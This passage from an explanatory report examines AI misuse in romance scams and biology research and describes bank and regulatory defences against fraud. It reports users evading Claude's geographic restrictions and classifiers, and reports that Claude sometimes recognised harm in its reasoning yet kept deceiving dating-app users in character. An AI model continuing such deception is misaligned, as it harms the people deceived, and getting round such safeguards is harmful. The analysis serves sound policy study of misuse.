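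In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model fell short of the company's higher danger level, which concerns new kinds of weapon, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

Still, the argument that experts gain more from AI than beginners do is stronger than the evidence for it. No published trial has randomly assigned trained biologists to do this kind of laboratory work with or without AI, as Active Site did with beginners. The existing evidence comes from written plans, ratings and estimates of time saved, and beginners' results also looked most impressive in written plans, before anyone tested them in a laboratory. The larger gain for experts in OpenAI's 2024 study could easily have been due to chance. In Active Site's trial, participants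 with more experience of biology did not benefit noticeably more from AI than the rest, but nearly all participants were beginners and the trial was too small to detect a moderate difference.

Experts may also need the help less. Several specialists who tested Mythos Preview said it was most useful in the areas they knew least about. One of them warned that this impression could be misleading, because people have trouble spotting errors outside their own field.

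Novices still matter because there are many more of them. The disagreement is partly about whether to worry more about many new attackers or a small number of more capable ones. A trial with only one group cannot measure both dangers. People between the two groups, such as those with a science degree but little laboratory experience, may deserve more attention than either. Anthropic asked some of its research fellows with scientific backgrounds to attempt a design exercise with Mythos 5.1. The graders rated the results only marginally feasible, and the fellows found that they had to draw on their own knowledge to get useful answers.

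Companies have acted while this dispute continues. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the agent as highly capable in biology as a precaution, but acknowledged in the *ChatGPT agent* system card that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. More than a year later, Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 could do this, and chose to assume that it could.

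### What results from older models can still tell us

The models in the Active Site trial are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that current models could do. Today's models make fewer errors, use more tools and can carry out long tasks on their own, so a beginner has less need to ask the right question at each step.

However, higher test scores alone are a poor reason to expect a different result. The models participants could use included OpenAI's o3, which had already scored about twice as high as virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, yet there was no clear gain in the laboratory. A rise from 44 to 61 percent on the same test is therefore weak evidence of what a beginner could now achieve. Evidence that the newer models fix the particular errors that held participants back, or that beginners can get more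 out of them, would be more informative.

Repeating the trial with current models would be the most direct way to find out, but a trial of the same size could well be inconclusive again. In the internet group, 6.6 percent succeeded. By a standard formula, researchers would need about 300 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Active Site had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds from that rate. Each participant would need weeks of laboratory time, and newer models might be released before the results were ready. Researchers could learn more from a smaller trial by choosing tasks at which more beginners succeed, or by registering in advance a measure of how far each person gets. Mowshowitz doubts that the companies' present methods would catch a sudden jump in ability before it mattered, and complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would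 have put Mythos 5.2 over the higher danger level.

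## What AI companies have seen on their own systems

Experiments can show what people are able to do with a model, but not how many people actually try to misuse one. AI companies can see some of these attempts in their users' requests, and several now publish accounts of the misuse they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations, including fraud and biology cases, that the company's investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They picked cases that were notable and new, so the report indicates what kinds of misuse occur but not how common each kind is. None of the fraud or biology cases involved Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable models.

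### A dating network staffed mostly by AI

A China-based app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps aimed at users in the United States, and to run AI personas on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human, but about three in four profiles that a user saw were AI personas, and the rest belonged to real people whom the studio paid. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people.

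| Who or what | Job in the network |
| --- | --- |
| Claude | Held the personas' conversations, about 2.36 million messages in two weeks |
| Paid workers | Took live video calls, followed users on social media and chatted with some of them |
| A small model from another company | Suggested replies to the workers and checked photos and voices |
| An image-editing model | Made profile pictures |
| The apps' own software | Charged for messages and invented likes and visitors |

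The studio used people where AI was least convincing. A user with doubts might ask for a video call. Claude's personas had instructions to avoid these calls, but a worker could accept them. Seeing a real person on video then gave the user less reason to doubt the other profiles. A model also partly automated the workers' chats by suggesting three replies, and the worker tapped one.

Users had a limited allowance for matches and messages and bought coins when it ran out. In the email scams Herley described, every reply made work for the fraudster, and most of that work was wasted. Here a reply cost very little and could bring in money even if the user never made a large payment. Anthropic gives no figure for what users spent, so the total loss is unknown. Some of the harm was not financial. A few users told a persona about a serious illness or acute distress, and the persona kept up the pretence.

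The message count, about 169,000 a day, gives a rough idea of the labour Claude replaced. A person writing a message every 30 seconds for 12 hours would send 1,440, so the studio would have needed about 117 people typing without a break, or about half as many if the count includes the users' own messages. A large gang could hire that many people, so AI probably mattered less for making the scheme possible than for making it profitable when each conversation brought in only a small sum.

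### Why no single conversation gave the fraud away

The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app. Many people use such apps knowing that their partner is a program, and they may want it to stay in character even when they ask if it is real. The dating network was a fraud because the studio told users that everyone was human and charged them on that basis. The advertising and payments did not appear in the conversations, so a reviewer who read one would have seen little more than a flirtatious chat.

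Splitting the work among several AI providers made the fraud even harder to detect. The company that supplied the reply suggestions could see short messages, and the one that supplied the profile pictures could see images of faces. The studio also hid parts of the apps from the app stores' reviewers. Recognising the fraud required combining information that different companies held.

In a small number of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, however, Claude identified the harm in the reasoning it wrote before answering, then replied in character anyway. Better training might have stopped some of those replies, but it would have done little about the great majority of exchanges, in which the text gave no sign of anything wrong.

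### From a writing aid to an automatic partner

A year earlier, Anthropic had described a simpler business, a bot on the messaging service Telegram that wrote messages for romance scammers. It offered several AI models and recommended Claude for its emotional intelligence. The bot had more than 10,000 users a month, not counting their victims. Scammers still had to find targets and carry on the conversations using the bot's messages.

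Anthropic calls the 2026 network much larger, but the published figures count different things. If each of the bot's 10,000 users wrote to just three people a month, they would have reached more people than the dating network did in its two weeks. But some of those users may have just been curious and never deceived anybody. The clearer difference is that the dating network's personas answered by themselves, while the bot only helped a scammer answer.

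Other operations fall between the two. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating agency to young men in Indonesia. An AI chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist and passed the men on to human staff, who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the men to pay for a series of "tasks". The scammers also used ChatGPT for office work, such as translating between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and for daily reports on how much more money they might get from each victim.

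OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes the company's most recent scam case, also from Cambodia. One network ran romance, investment and gambling scams, impersonated the police, and sometimes combined these in one scheme. Its members used ChatGPT for fake personas, translations and pictures of forged documents. They also kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations mentioned escape attempts. This fits what trafficking survivors told Gressel and colleagues, and it suggests that the network used AI to help manage forced labour rather than to replace it.

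### Mostly old scams, done faster

These cases agree fairly well with the phishing experiments, in which AI's clearest advantage was its low cost. At an OpenAI event in October 2025, one of the company's investigators called the vast majority of the scam activity it sees "more prosaic" and said scammers mainly use AI to write faster, translate and automate their work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) likewise found criminals adding AI to their existing routines instead of building new ones around it. In a scam that offered fraud victims fake legal help to recover their money, the scammers used ChatGPT most often for translation.

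A well-written scam also has to reach people. OpenAI thought that targeted advertisements did much to bring men to the fake dating agency. A scammer who already writes well but cannot reach new people would gain little from AI that writes better.

The clearest exception is a fraud on employers that Anthropic described in its 2025 report. North Korean workers used false identities to get remote programming jobs at Western technology companies and sent their earnings home. North Korea had previously trained such workers for years. Those Anthropic observed seemed unable to write basic code or a professional message in English without Claude, yet they passed interviews and kept their jobs. About 80 percent of their use of Claude was consistent with doing the work. Because the whole job took place on a computer, AI was able to supply skill as well as labour, much as people fear it could in biology.

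OpenAI estimates from its own internal signals that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. Even if the estimate is right, it is little help in judging the balance of harm, because a pensioner may ask about one suspicious letter while a scammer may use one translated script on hundreds of people. The estimate also counts only the scamming that OpenAI recognises, and the dating network shows that a scam can look like ordinary use.

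### Five biology cases

The September 2026 report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that, in Anthropic's view, could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic knew of no other company that had published such evidence. It did not name the researchers, their institutions or their countries, or claim that any of the researchers intended harm. In all five cases, the users had bypassed Anthropic's geographic restrictions on using its models.

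| Kind of user | Kind of help | Anthropic's judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers on a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some with military links | Claude's safeguards blocked help with a grant application; Claude later edited research texts | Highly concerning, partly because a military institute was to do the work |
| A researcher with apparently credible institutional ties | Planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks | Limited uplift, mostly clerical, but evidence of an active research programme of concern |
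| A reseller's customer, applying on behalf of a state-linked laboratory | A complete grant application in about an hour | Equally useful for protective and harmful purposes |
| A researcher in a state-supported programme | Building a database and research software | Could produce medicines or harmful substances |
| A researcher in a national programme | Computer-based research and progress reports | Similar dual-use concern, along with a request to keep some descriptions vague |

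News coverage tended to say that Anthropic had blocked these efforts. The *New York Times* story by Volz was headlined *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, and the subtitle of *Anthropic report*, by the physician Gounder (2026), refers to five blocked chats. This wording makes the safeguards sound more effective than they were, because Claude gave some help in every case and Anthropic did not ban the accounts it had identified until it had investigated them.

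In the second case, the safeguards limited the help by blocking the requests on Anthropic's stronger models, and the researcher used two weaker ones instead. In the last three cases, the work went ahead largely unhindered. Anthropic had designed its classifiers mainly to stop novices from getting help with known weapons of catastrophic potential, and these projects didn't fit that description. A classifier broad enough to stop them would also have stopped a lot of medical research.

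Anthropic says it banned the users in the last two cases because of their location. A scientist in a country where Claude is available might have asked the same questions without being banned. The cases therefore do not show where the company draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable research.

Claude's effect is also hard to judge. Writing a grant application in an hour instead of several weeks saves a scientist time, but it does not provide a laboratory or the skills to work in one, both of which these users probably already had. Anthropic says that in the cases with harmful potential, Claude's help ranged from organising documents to real acceleration of research. That is the company's own estimate, and nobody can compare these projects with identical ones done without AI.

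### What the cases say about who is trying

All five cases involved working scientists, whereas much of the concern about AI and biology has been about novices. This strengthens the argument for running laboratory trials with trained people as well as beginners. It doesn't show that novices aren't trying, because a beginner who asks openly for something dangerous will often be refused automatically, and the company may not consider that notable enough to publish. Anthropic says that open malice usually indicates an unsophisticated user.

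Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity connected with institutions of states it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for harm, though it did not say how many. The total is useful because readers can compare the alarming examples against it. But the search covered only one group of institutions, so it can't show what share of all biological research on Claude is worrying or how often people outside those institutions seek dangerous help.

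### Two readings of the same evidence

Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs, read the report before its release. Volz quotes him calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Jacob Klein, who leads the Anthropic team that investigates misuse, was more cautious, even about the case involving a military institution. He found it concerning that such an institution was doing the research, but said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn it into a weapon. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who also read the report early, saw the cases as real-world support for the fear that bad actors are seeking covert help from AI.

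Part of the disagreement may come from what each person already believed. As an invented example, suppose warning signs like those in the report appear in 90 percent of projects that serve a weapons programme and 20 percent of projects that do not. If one project in 100 serves such a programme, only about 4 percent of the projects with warning signs do. If 20 in 100 serve one, about 53 percent of the projects with warning signs do. Weber told Volz that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons. Someone who already believes this will reasonably find the cases more alarming than someone who knows only what a user typed.

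But Anthropic did not name the countries involved, so a reader cannot tell whether Weber's point about those three applies. The warning signs also have possible innocent explanations. A scientist in a country where Anthropic offers no service has to hide their location to use Claude, even for vaccine research. Military institutes also do defensive research to protect troops from disease. The researcher who wanted vague progress reports may have been hiding a weapon or following an ordinary secrecy rule. The public evidence supports Anthropic's description of the cases as possible misuse better than Weber's description of the users as weapons developers.

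This uncertainty does not make the bans unreasonable, because a missed weapons project could kill many people, while a mistaken ban deprives a scientist of a useful tool. Anthropic said the cases were not evidence of an imminent biological threat that Claude was making worse, but it thought they showed that dual-use research efforts tied to states of concern routinely evade its access controls. Anthropic and Weber both concluded that only vetted users should have access to the most sensitive abilities.

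Others object to leaving such decisions to companies. In WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have* (2026), an Associated Press story, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun says AI firms make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. Gounder points out that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that no legal guardrails exist. Both objections apply even if Anthropic judged these particular scientists correctly, since another company could have seen the same conversations and done nothing.

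### Why fraud comes to light and intent in biology does not

Fraud leaves victims and other traces, so investigators often have evidence from outside the AI company. OpenAI began its July 2026 investigation after a tip from WhatsApp, and Anthropic found the romance-scam bot through an independent researcher. The FBI and at least one law firm whose name the scammers had used issued public warnings about the fake legal-help scheme.

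A victim who enjoyed a few weeks of conversation on the dating apps and then lost interest might never learn that the other person did not exist. The studio's software also tracked which users were growing suspicious. But once somebody investigates, a few facts are enough to establish the fraud: the profiles claimed to be human, most of them were not, and people paid.

In biology, there may be no comparable fact to find, because whether research is protective or harmful may depend on what somebody decides to do with the result years later. Until then, there is no victim to complain. A company can see that a scientist asked for help with a statistical analysis, but not who will read the finished paper.

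The scientists may not know either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work, because their superiors had not told them its overall aim. If such a researcher used an AI model today, they could answer every question about their purpose honestly and still be helping to build a weapon. Reading more of their conversations would not reveal the programme's aim, so evidence of it would have to come from other sources, such as inspectors, intelligence agencies or defectors. Biopreparat's first deputy director, who defected to the United States in 1992, was one of those who revealed what it was doing.

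Companies can learn from a confirmed fraud which patterns to look for next time. But when a biology case is never resolved, investigators don't learn whether their suspicion was correct, so they may keep mistaking ordinary research for a threat, or the reverse.

### Who can check the companies' accounts

Outsiders can check some of the fraud evidence. Anthropic published names of the dating apps and web addresses that the studio used, and gave further details to Apple, Google and other AI companies. A journalist could look for the apps and for people who had paid for them. The biology cases are much harder to check because Anthropic withheld identifying details, with good reason, as publishing them could have endangered innocent scientists. Readers therefore have to trust how Anthropic selected and summarized these cases. It shared its findings from the first case with government authorities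 and the other AI companies affected.

Some people do not trust Anthropic's report. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes a social media user who complained that Anthropic was again saying things "that cannot be verified". Combs also mentions accusations that AI companies spread panic to show off how powerful their models are. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when it published the report, so it had an obvious interest in its reputation.

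That interest could bias the report in either direction. The report makes Claude look valuable when it describes scientists going to great lengths to use it, but the thousands of fake lovers and the unblocked research make Anthropic's safeguards look poor. A company that only wanted praise would probably have left out the operator who came back within days of a ban. But the report also supports policies that Anthropic already favours, such as identity checks for sensitive research. An independent body could settle some of these doubts if it had access to the records and permission to publish a judgement without the names.

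OpenAI's figures have a different weakness, because the company learns about losses mainly from what scammers type into ChatGPT, which it says it cannot confirm. For both Cambodian romance scam networks, this evidence suggested contact with hundreds of targets. Such figures could be too high, because workers who report to a boss have reason to exaggerate, or too low, because workers who use ChatGPT only for difficult messages will leave most victims out.

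### What one company cannot see

Each company sees a different part of a crime. AI providers see requests to their own models, while Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* mostly covers what Google can observe through its email, advertising and app services, such as accounts that imitate police forces and loan apps that become harmful after an update. One of its four trends is "AI cryptocurrency investments", but the examples are fake giveaways, bogus mining software and tutorials with code that empties the victim's account. A criminal could carry out any of these without AI, so the label is as ambiguous here as in the FBI's complaint records.

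Criminals also move between models. OpenAI noticed in 2025 that more of the people it banned were using several models, and the dating studio used each one for a different task. A decline in misuse on one service may therefore only mean that users have gone elsewhere. If they run an open-weight model on their own machines, no provider can see their requests. Company reports are likely to miss the people who take the most care to avoid detection, and in biology those people could be the most dangerous.

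For similar reasons, the number of cases doesn't measure the size of the problem. WPTV's *Evolution not revolution* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since early 2024. That total covers several kinds of misuse, and a single network may have had one victim or thousands. A rise in the next total could come from more crime, better detection or a decision to publish more. To measure a trend, a company would have to examine a random sample of its traffic in the same way each year and report how much misuse it found. Even that would miss cases like the dating network unless reviewers looked at whole accounts instead of single conversations.

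The least is known about what happens after a ban. In the first biology case, the platform's operator regained access to Claude within days, and the research continued. Anthropic banned the dating studio's accounts and warned the other AI providers, but this doesn't show that the apps closed or that anyone got their money back. The people OpenAI banned in Cambodia may have opened new accounts, switched to another model or gone back to writing their own messages.

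## How fraud is contained

Banks and governments treat fraud as a continuing loss, much as shops treat theft. They try to reduce it, catch it early and repair the damage, but they do not expect to end it. This is reasonable because most of what victims lose is money, which can be repaid.

When a scam must get past several barriers, no single barrier has to be very good. If there are six and each stops 30 percent of the attempts that reach it, about 12 percent get through, or somewhat more if the most convincing scams are good at passing all six.

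Suppose a retired teacher in Leeds gets a call that seems to come from her bank. The caller, reading a script written by an AI model, warns her that criminals are about to empty her account and persuades her to move £5,000 to a "safe" one. Several companies have a chance to stop the fraud.

### Before the money moves

The AI provider could refuse to write the script or ban the person who asked for it. But a script for a fake bank call looks much like a script for a real one, and, as the dating-app network showed, one provider may see only a small part of a fraud. Messaging companies ban accounts too. Meta said in August 2025 that in six months it had closed 6.8 million WhatsApp accounts linked to scam centres. A scammer can open another account, so that figure does not measure how many people kept their money as a result.

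Bans can still help by raising scammers' costs. The scam in the earlier example earned 50 cents per attempt and cost five cents, so bans that added 50 cents to the cost of each attempt would make it unprofitable.

Telephone companies can block calls and texts that carry a forged number or name. Singapore set up a register of text-message sender names in 2022, and its authorities reported that scams by text fell 64 percent between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. Total scam cases still rose by about a third in 2022, so criminals evidently reached people in other ways.

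In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal deceives the victim into transferring money. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK payments regulator commissioned, cites figures showing that 69 percent of these scams start on online platforms but account for only 30 percent of the money lost. Another 12 percent start with calls or texts and account for 31 percent of the money. On average, a scam that begins with a call or text therefore costs about six times as much as one that begins online.

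### At the victim's bank

When the teacher enters the details of the "safe" account, her bank can check whether the name she typed matches the name on that account. A mismatch might make her stop, unless the caller has told her to expect one. If the caller has given her the real account holder's name, there will be no mismatch.

It is hard to say how much fraud name checks prevent. The largest UK banking groups introduced them from 2020, covering about 90 percent of relevant payments, so Frontier thinks most of the effect came before its data begin. Banks in the euro area have had to make the checks since October 2025. The Bank of Portugal's service ran them on 404 million payments in its first year, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026), but that number doesn't measure how much fraud they prevented.

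A bank can also delay a payment, which gives the customer time to think or talk to somebody else. UK banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours since October 2024. The European Union's planned rules add a delay, four hours by default, before a customer's request to raise a payment limit takes effect. Customers may switch the delay off, but that change is also delayed, so a fraudulent caller can't get the delay removed immediately.

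One firm told Frontier that after it introduced payment holds, its losses were about half what it had forecast. It had also added new detection software, clearer name checks and more warnings, so the holds account for only part of the difference, and the forecast may have been too high.

Confirming through a second channel, such as a code sent to the customer's phone, works well against criminals who have stolen a password. Google reported in 2019 that text-message codes stopped 96 percent of bulk phishing attacks on its accounts and 76 percent of targeted ones. But criminals can talk people into reading the code aloud. UK Finance's *Half Year Fraud Report 2025* (2025), from the British banks' trade body, describes criminals using codes obtained this way to set up digital wallets and spend the victim's money.

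A code would not help the teacher, because she is the genuine customer and wants to make the payment. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) found less fraud in payments that customers approved in a banking app than in those approved in a browser. But the two groups may differ in other ways, and fraud in the app payments was growing faster.

### What detection software can do

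Banks also use AI to look for payments that are unusual for the customer, the recipient or the device. This is difficult because scams are such a small share of all payments. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is a scam, and the software catches 80 percent of scams while wrongly flagging 0.5 percent of honest payments. In a million payments, it catches 80 scams and flags about 5,000 honest payments, or more than 60 for every scam caught. A setting that flagged only 0.05 percent of honest payments might catch 50 scams and flag about 500 honest payments. Which setting is better depends on how much trouble each false alarm causes.

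The published results are encouraging but hard to interpret. UK Finance says banks prevented £682 million of card fraud in the first half of 2025, more than twice what criminals stole, but a criminal who tries again after a refusal may add to that total several times. Buying fraud-detection software also does not guarantee a good result. PYMNTS's *Banks Narrow Fraud Technology Divide but Deliver Uneven Results* (2026) reports that smaller American banks and credit unions now use similar kinds of AI and behavioural analysis, but their losses still differ.

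### The account that receives the money

The "safe" account probably belongs to a money mule, someone who receives stolen money and passes it on. The bank holding the account can freeze the money if it spots signs of a mule, such as large sums that arrive from strangers and leave within minutes.

Banks have to act quickly to recover the money, because UK transfers arrive almost at once and the next transfer may take it abroad. Frontier found that banks recovered 16 percent of the money in scam claims that qualified for repayment, and recovered nothing in 72 percent of those claims. Once the teacher's £5,000 has gone, the main question is who bears the loss.

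### Who pays

The law has long treated a payment that a criminal makes differently from one that the victim makes. A Polish bank customer who was selling something online followed a buyer's link to a fake banking page and entered her login details, which the criminal used to take about €700. *Payment services* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of its October judgment on the case, explains that a bank must refund such a payment at once, even if it thinks the customer was grossly negligent. The bank can try to recover the money from the customer later, but it has to prove the negligence. It can refuse the immediate refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports them to the authorities.

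The teacher made her payment herself, so in most countries she would have a much weaker claim. In the UK, a voluntary code covered many large banks until 2024. In 2023, its members repaid 68 percent of the money their customers lost to scams of this kind, while other firms repaid 17 percent.

Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to repay most victims within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank pays and recovers half from the firm that received the money. The victim's bank may deduct up to £100, and it may refuse the claim if the customer ignored clear warnings or was otherwise very careless, unless the customer was vulnerable. The teacher would therefore get back at least £4,900, with each bank bearing about half.

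The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims had received £316 million by the end of March 2026, 88 percent of the money lost in claims that qualified. Firms settled 82 percent of claims within five business days. But nearly a third of all claims did not qualify, for example because they were disputes with a trader about poor goods.

Frontier used a broader measure that includes payments the rule does not cover, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges. It found that firms repaid 65 percent of all confirmed losses, up from 54 percent before the rule. The share repaid ranged from 21 to 94 percent across firms, partly because firms kept records differently. Only about half of victims ask for their money back.

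### Did the UK rule reduce fraud?

Losses to these scams were about 21 percent lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million. The rule took effect for every firm at the same time, so Frontier had no comparison group and could not measure how much of the fall the rule caused.

The pattern across firms suggests that the rule mattered. The five firms that had been receiving the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52 to 94 percent, while the five receiving the least cut it by at most 23 percent. Some of this would have happened anyway, because a firm that has just had an unusually bad period tends to improve. But the worst firms had been receiving 25 to 40 times as much as the best, a gap too large to be explained by luck. Several firms also said in interviews that the prospect of paying victims had led them to spend more on prevention.

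More recent figures are less favourable. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that losses to authorised fraud were 22 percent higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. UK Finance, the source of these figures, counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier counted it when the victim paid. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so Frontier argued that a rise in claims during 2025 largely reflected payments made before the rule. That explanation is weaker for 2026, because the rule was just starting 18 months earlier. Frontier's data stop in September 2025, so some of the fall may have reversed since then.

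Some fraud has probably also moved to payments the rule does not cover. Losses on transfers abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were already growing before the rule.

The rule's net financial benefit depends on how much of that shift it caused. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, less than the £73 million fall in fraud. If Frontier counts the whole rise in foreign transfers as a cost of the rule and adds an estimate for scams that victims have yet to report, the result ranges from a net cost of £4 million to a net benefit of £8 million. Frontier thinks the true result is better, since fraud would probably have grown without the rule, partly because of AI. The calculation also leaves out the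 distress that people avoided.

### How liability changes spending

A bank has little financial reason to prevent losses that fall on its customers. Suppose a control costs £1 million a year and would stop £3 million of scam payments in that time. A bank that repays 17 percent of such losses would save £510,000, so it would lose money by installing the control. If it had to bear half of the losses, it would save £1.5 million, which is more than the control costs.

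Even when banks share the cost of fraud, a bank may have no financial reason to buy a control that would prevent more in losses than it costs. If the control cost £2 million and prevented £3 million in losses, the victim's bank would save only £1.5 million, and the banks that receive the money would save the rest. But the split gives those banks a reason to look for mules, which few of them had before.

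Online platforms bear none of the cost of UK repayments, and some earn money from scam advertisements. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta's internal documents had projected that about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) argues that repaying victims is not stopping fraud, and calls for the communications regulator, Ofcom, to place the strongest duties on the largest platforms. The banks that UK Finance represents have an interest in others sharing the cost. Frontier's results suggest that the repayment rule did reduce some fraud, but the banks are right that it gives platforms no reason to remove scam advertisements.

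### Australia and the European Union

Australia and the EU are both trying to make more companies responsible, in different ways.

| | United Kingdom | Australia | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may have to pay | The victim's bank and the receiving bank, half each | Banks, telephone companies and platforms that fail in their duties | The victim's bank, which can recover the money from a platform that ignored a warning |
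| Which scams | Most consumer transfers within the UK | Scams that a firm lacked the required controls to prevent | Scams in which the criminal poses as the victim's own bank |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since October 2024 | Law passed in 2025; most duties start on 31 March 2027 | Final vote in Parliament due on 14 December |

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework makes a firm's liability depend on whether it had proper controls. Penalties can reach A$50 million per breach, and victims will be able to sue for damages, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026). A UK bank has to repay victims even if its controls were good, so it gains from any measure that prevents scams. An Australian firm will have a strong reason to meet the official standard but less reason to go beyond it.

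Someone will also have to work out which firms were at fault. Galvin and Kiley (2026) expect many victims to ask their bank for compensation without helping it identify the platform or telephone company that the scammer used. The government has proposed automatic compensation for losses under A$3,000, which would avoid an investigation in small cases. In mid-2026 it was still consulting on this proposal and on the detailed codes for each industry.

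The EU's Payment Services Regulation gives victims narrower protection. If the teacher lived in Lisbon, it would cover her because the caller posed as her bank, but she would have no right to a refund under this rule if the caller had posed as a police officer. To get a refund, she would have to tell the bank promptly and report the fraud to the police. The bank would then have 15 business days to repay her or explain its refusal. It could refuse only if it had good reasons to suspect her of fraud or gross negligence.

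Telephone and internet companies will also have to take measures against impersonation on their networks. Platforms that fail to remove fraudulent content after a warning will have to repay the banks that compensated its victims, according to The Brussels Times' *EU reaches deal on greater protection from payment fraud, hidden fees*. This gives platforms more reason to act on warnings than to search for scams before anyone complains.

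National governments have already approved the text, by 27 votes to 0 according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). Most of the regulation applies 21 months after it enters into force, and the extension of the name check to all credit transfers applies after 27 months. If the regulation enters into force in January 2027, the refunds would start in October 2028 and the wider name check in April 2029.

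### Teaching people to spot fakes

Many employers send their staff imitation phishing emails and give a short lesson to anyone who clicks. The largest trials have found that this training does little. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten such emails over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. Trained employees clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Most people spent a minute or less on the lesson. Staff who finished an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to click later, but people who finish lessons may be more careful to begin with.

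Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months and found that lessons of this kind did not make people more resistant, and may even have made them more likely to click. But when employees could report suspicious emails with a button, enough of them did so quickly for the company to detect new attacks early. One careless click can undo everyone else's care, so it makes more sense to train people to report suspicious emails, which can protect thousands of colleagues, than to expect everyone to be right every time.

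AI makes fakes even harder to spot because it removes the bad grammar that people used to look for, and the voice studies described earlier suggest that people can't rely on their ears either. SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026) argues that defences should change the economics of fraud instead of asking customers to look and listen more carefully.

Two cases from 2024 show why it helps to check a caller's identity rather than trust a familiar face or voice. An employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong was suspicious of a message that claimed to come from a senior manager. A video call with deepfakes of several colleagues convinced the employee, who sent about $25 million in 15 transfers. At Ferrari, an executive took a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive. The executive asked which book the chief executive had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller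 hung up.

The Ferrari executive had noticed something odd in the voice, but the question would have worked against even a perfect imitation. So would calling the person back on a number already on file, or requiring a second employee to approve any payment to a new account. These checks only work if people use them even when they suspect nothing, so a company does better to make them compulsory than to leave them to employees' judgement.

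Checks such as name matching are much less useful when the victim knowingly pays a person they have come to trust, as in romance and investment scams, because the name may match perfectly. Somebody has to persuade the victim to reconsider, and banks told Frontier that specialist staff often have to speak to customers directly to "break the spell". These conversations take time and skilled staff, so banks reserve them for the payments they consider riskiest.

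### What honest customers pay

False alarms delay legitimate payments such as rent, house purchases and wages. Before the UK rule began, the regulator estimated that these delays would cost consumers £6 million to £25 million a year. Frontier did not include its own estimate. Subtracting the regulator's estimate from Frontier's less favourable calculation gives a range from a net cost of £29 million to a net benefit of £2 million, again before counting any growth in fraud that the rule prevented.

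The extra checks fall mainly on payments abroad, cryptocurrency purchases and customers whom banks consider vulnerable or suspect of being money mules, so immigrants who send money home will face them more often than most people. Firms could also stop serving customers they think are risky, which would harm an honest customer more than a delayed payment would. Frontier found no clear evidence that this had happened, but it looked at only one year. The pressure is greatest on certain firms, including one whose repayment costs rose by 2.6 percent of its revenue.

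Another worry is that people will take less care if they expect a refund, or will invent scams to claim one. So far, UK firms have rejected only about 3 percent of claims because the customer was careless, and 0.2 percent because the claim was false. These figures may be too low, since firms told Frontier that carelessness is hard to establish, and some suspected more false claims than they could prove. One firm rejected over a quarter of its claims for carelessness, while others never did so. Only 24 percent of consumers knew about the refund rule in January 2025, so carelessness could increase as more people learn of it.

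## How biological misuse is prevented

Banks can learn from past frauds, but a successful biological attack might kill so many people that the aim is to prevent even the first one. AI companies therefore try to put safeguards in place before they release a model. DNA suppliers and public health measures provide other barriers.

Several imperfect barriers can prevent every biological attack if there are few attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people make a serious attempt over ten years and that three barriers each stop 80 percent of the attempts that reach them. Only 0.8 percent of attempts get past all three, so the chance that at least one of the 20 people gets through is about 15 percent. If a million scams were attempted, the same barriers would let 8,000 through.

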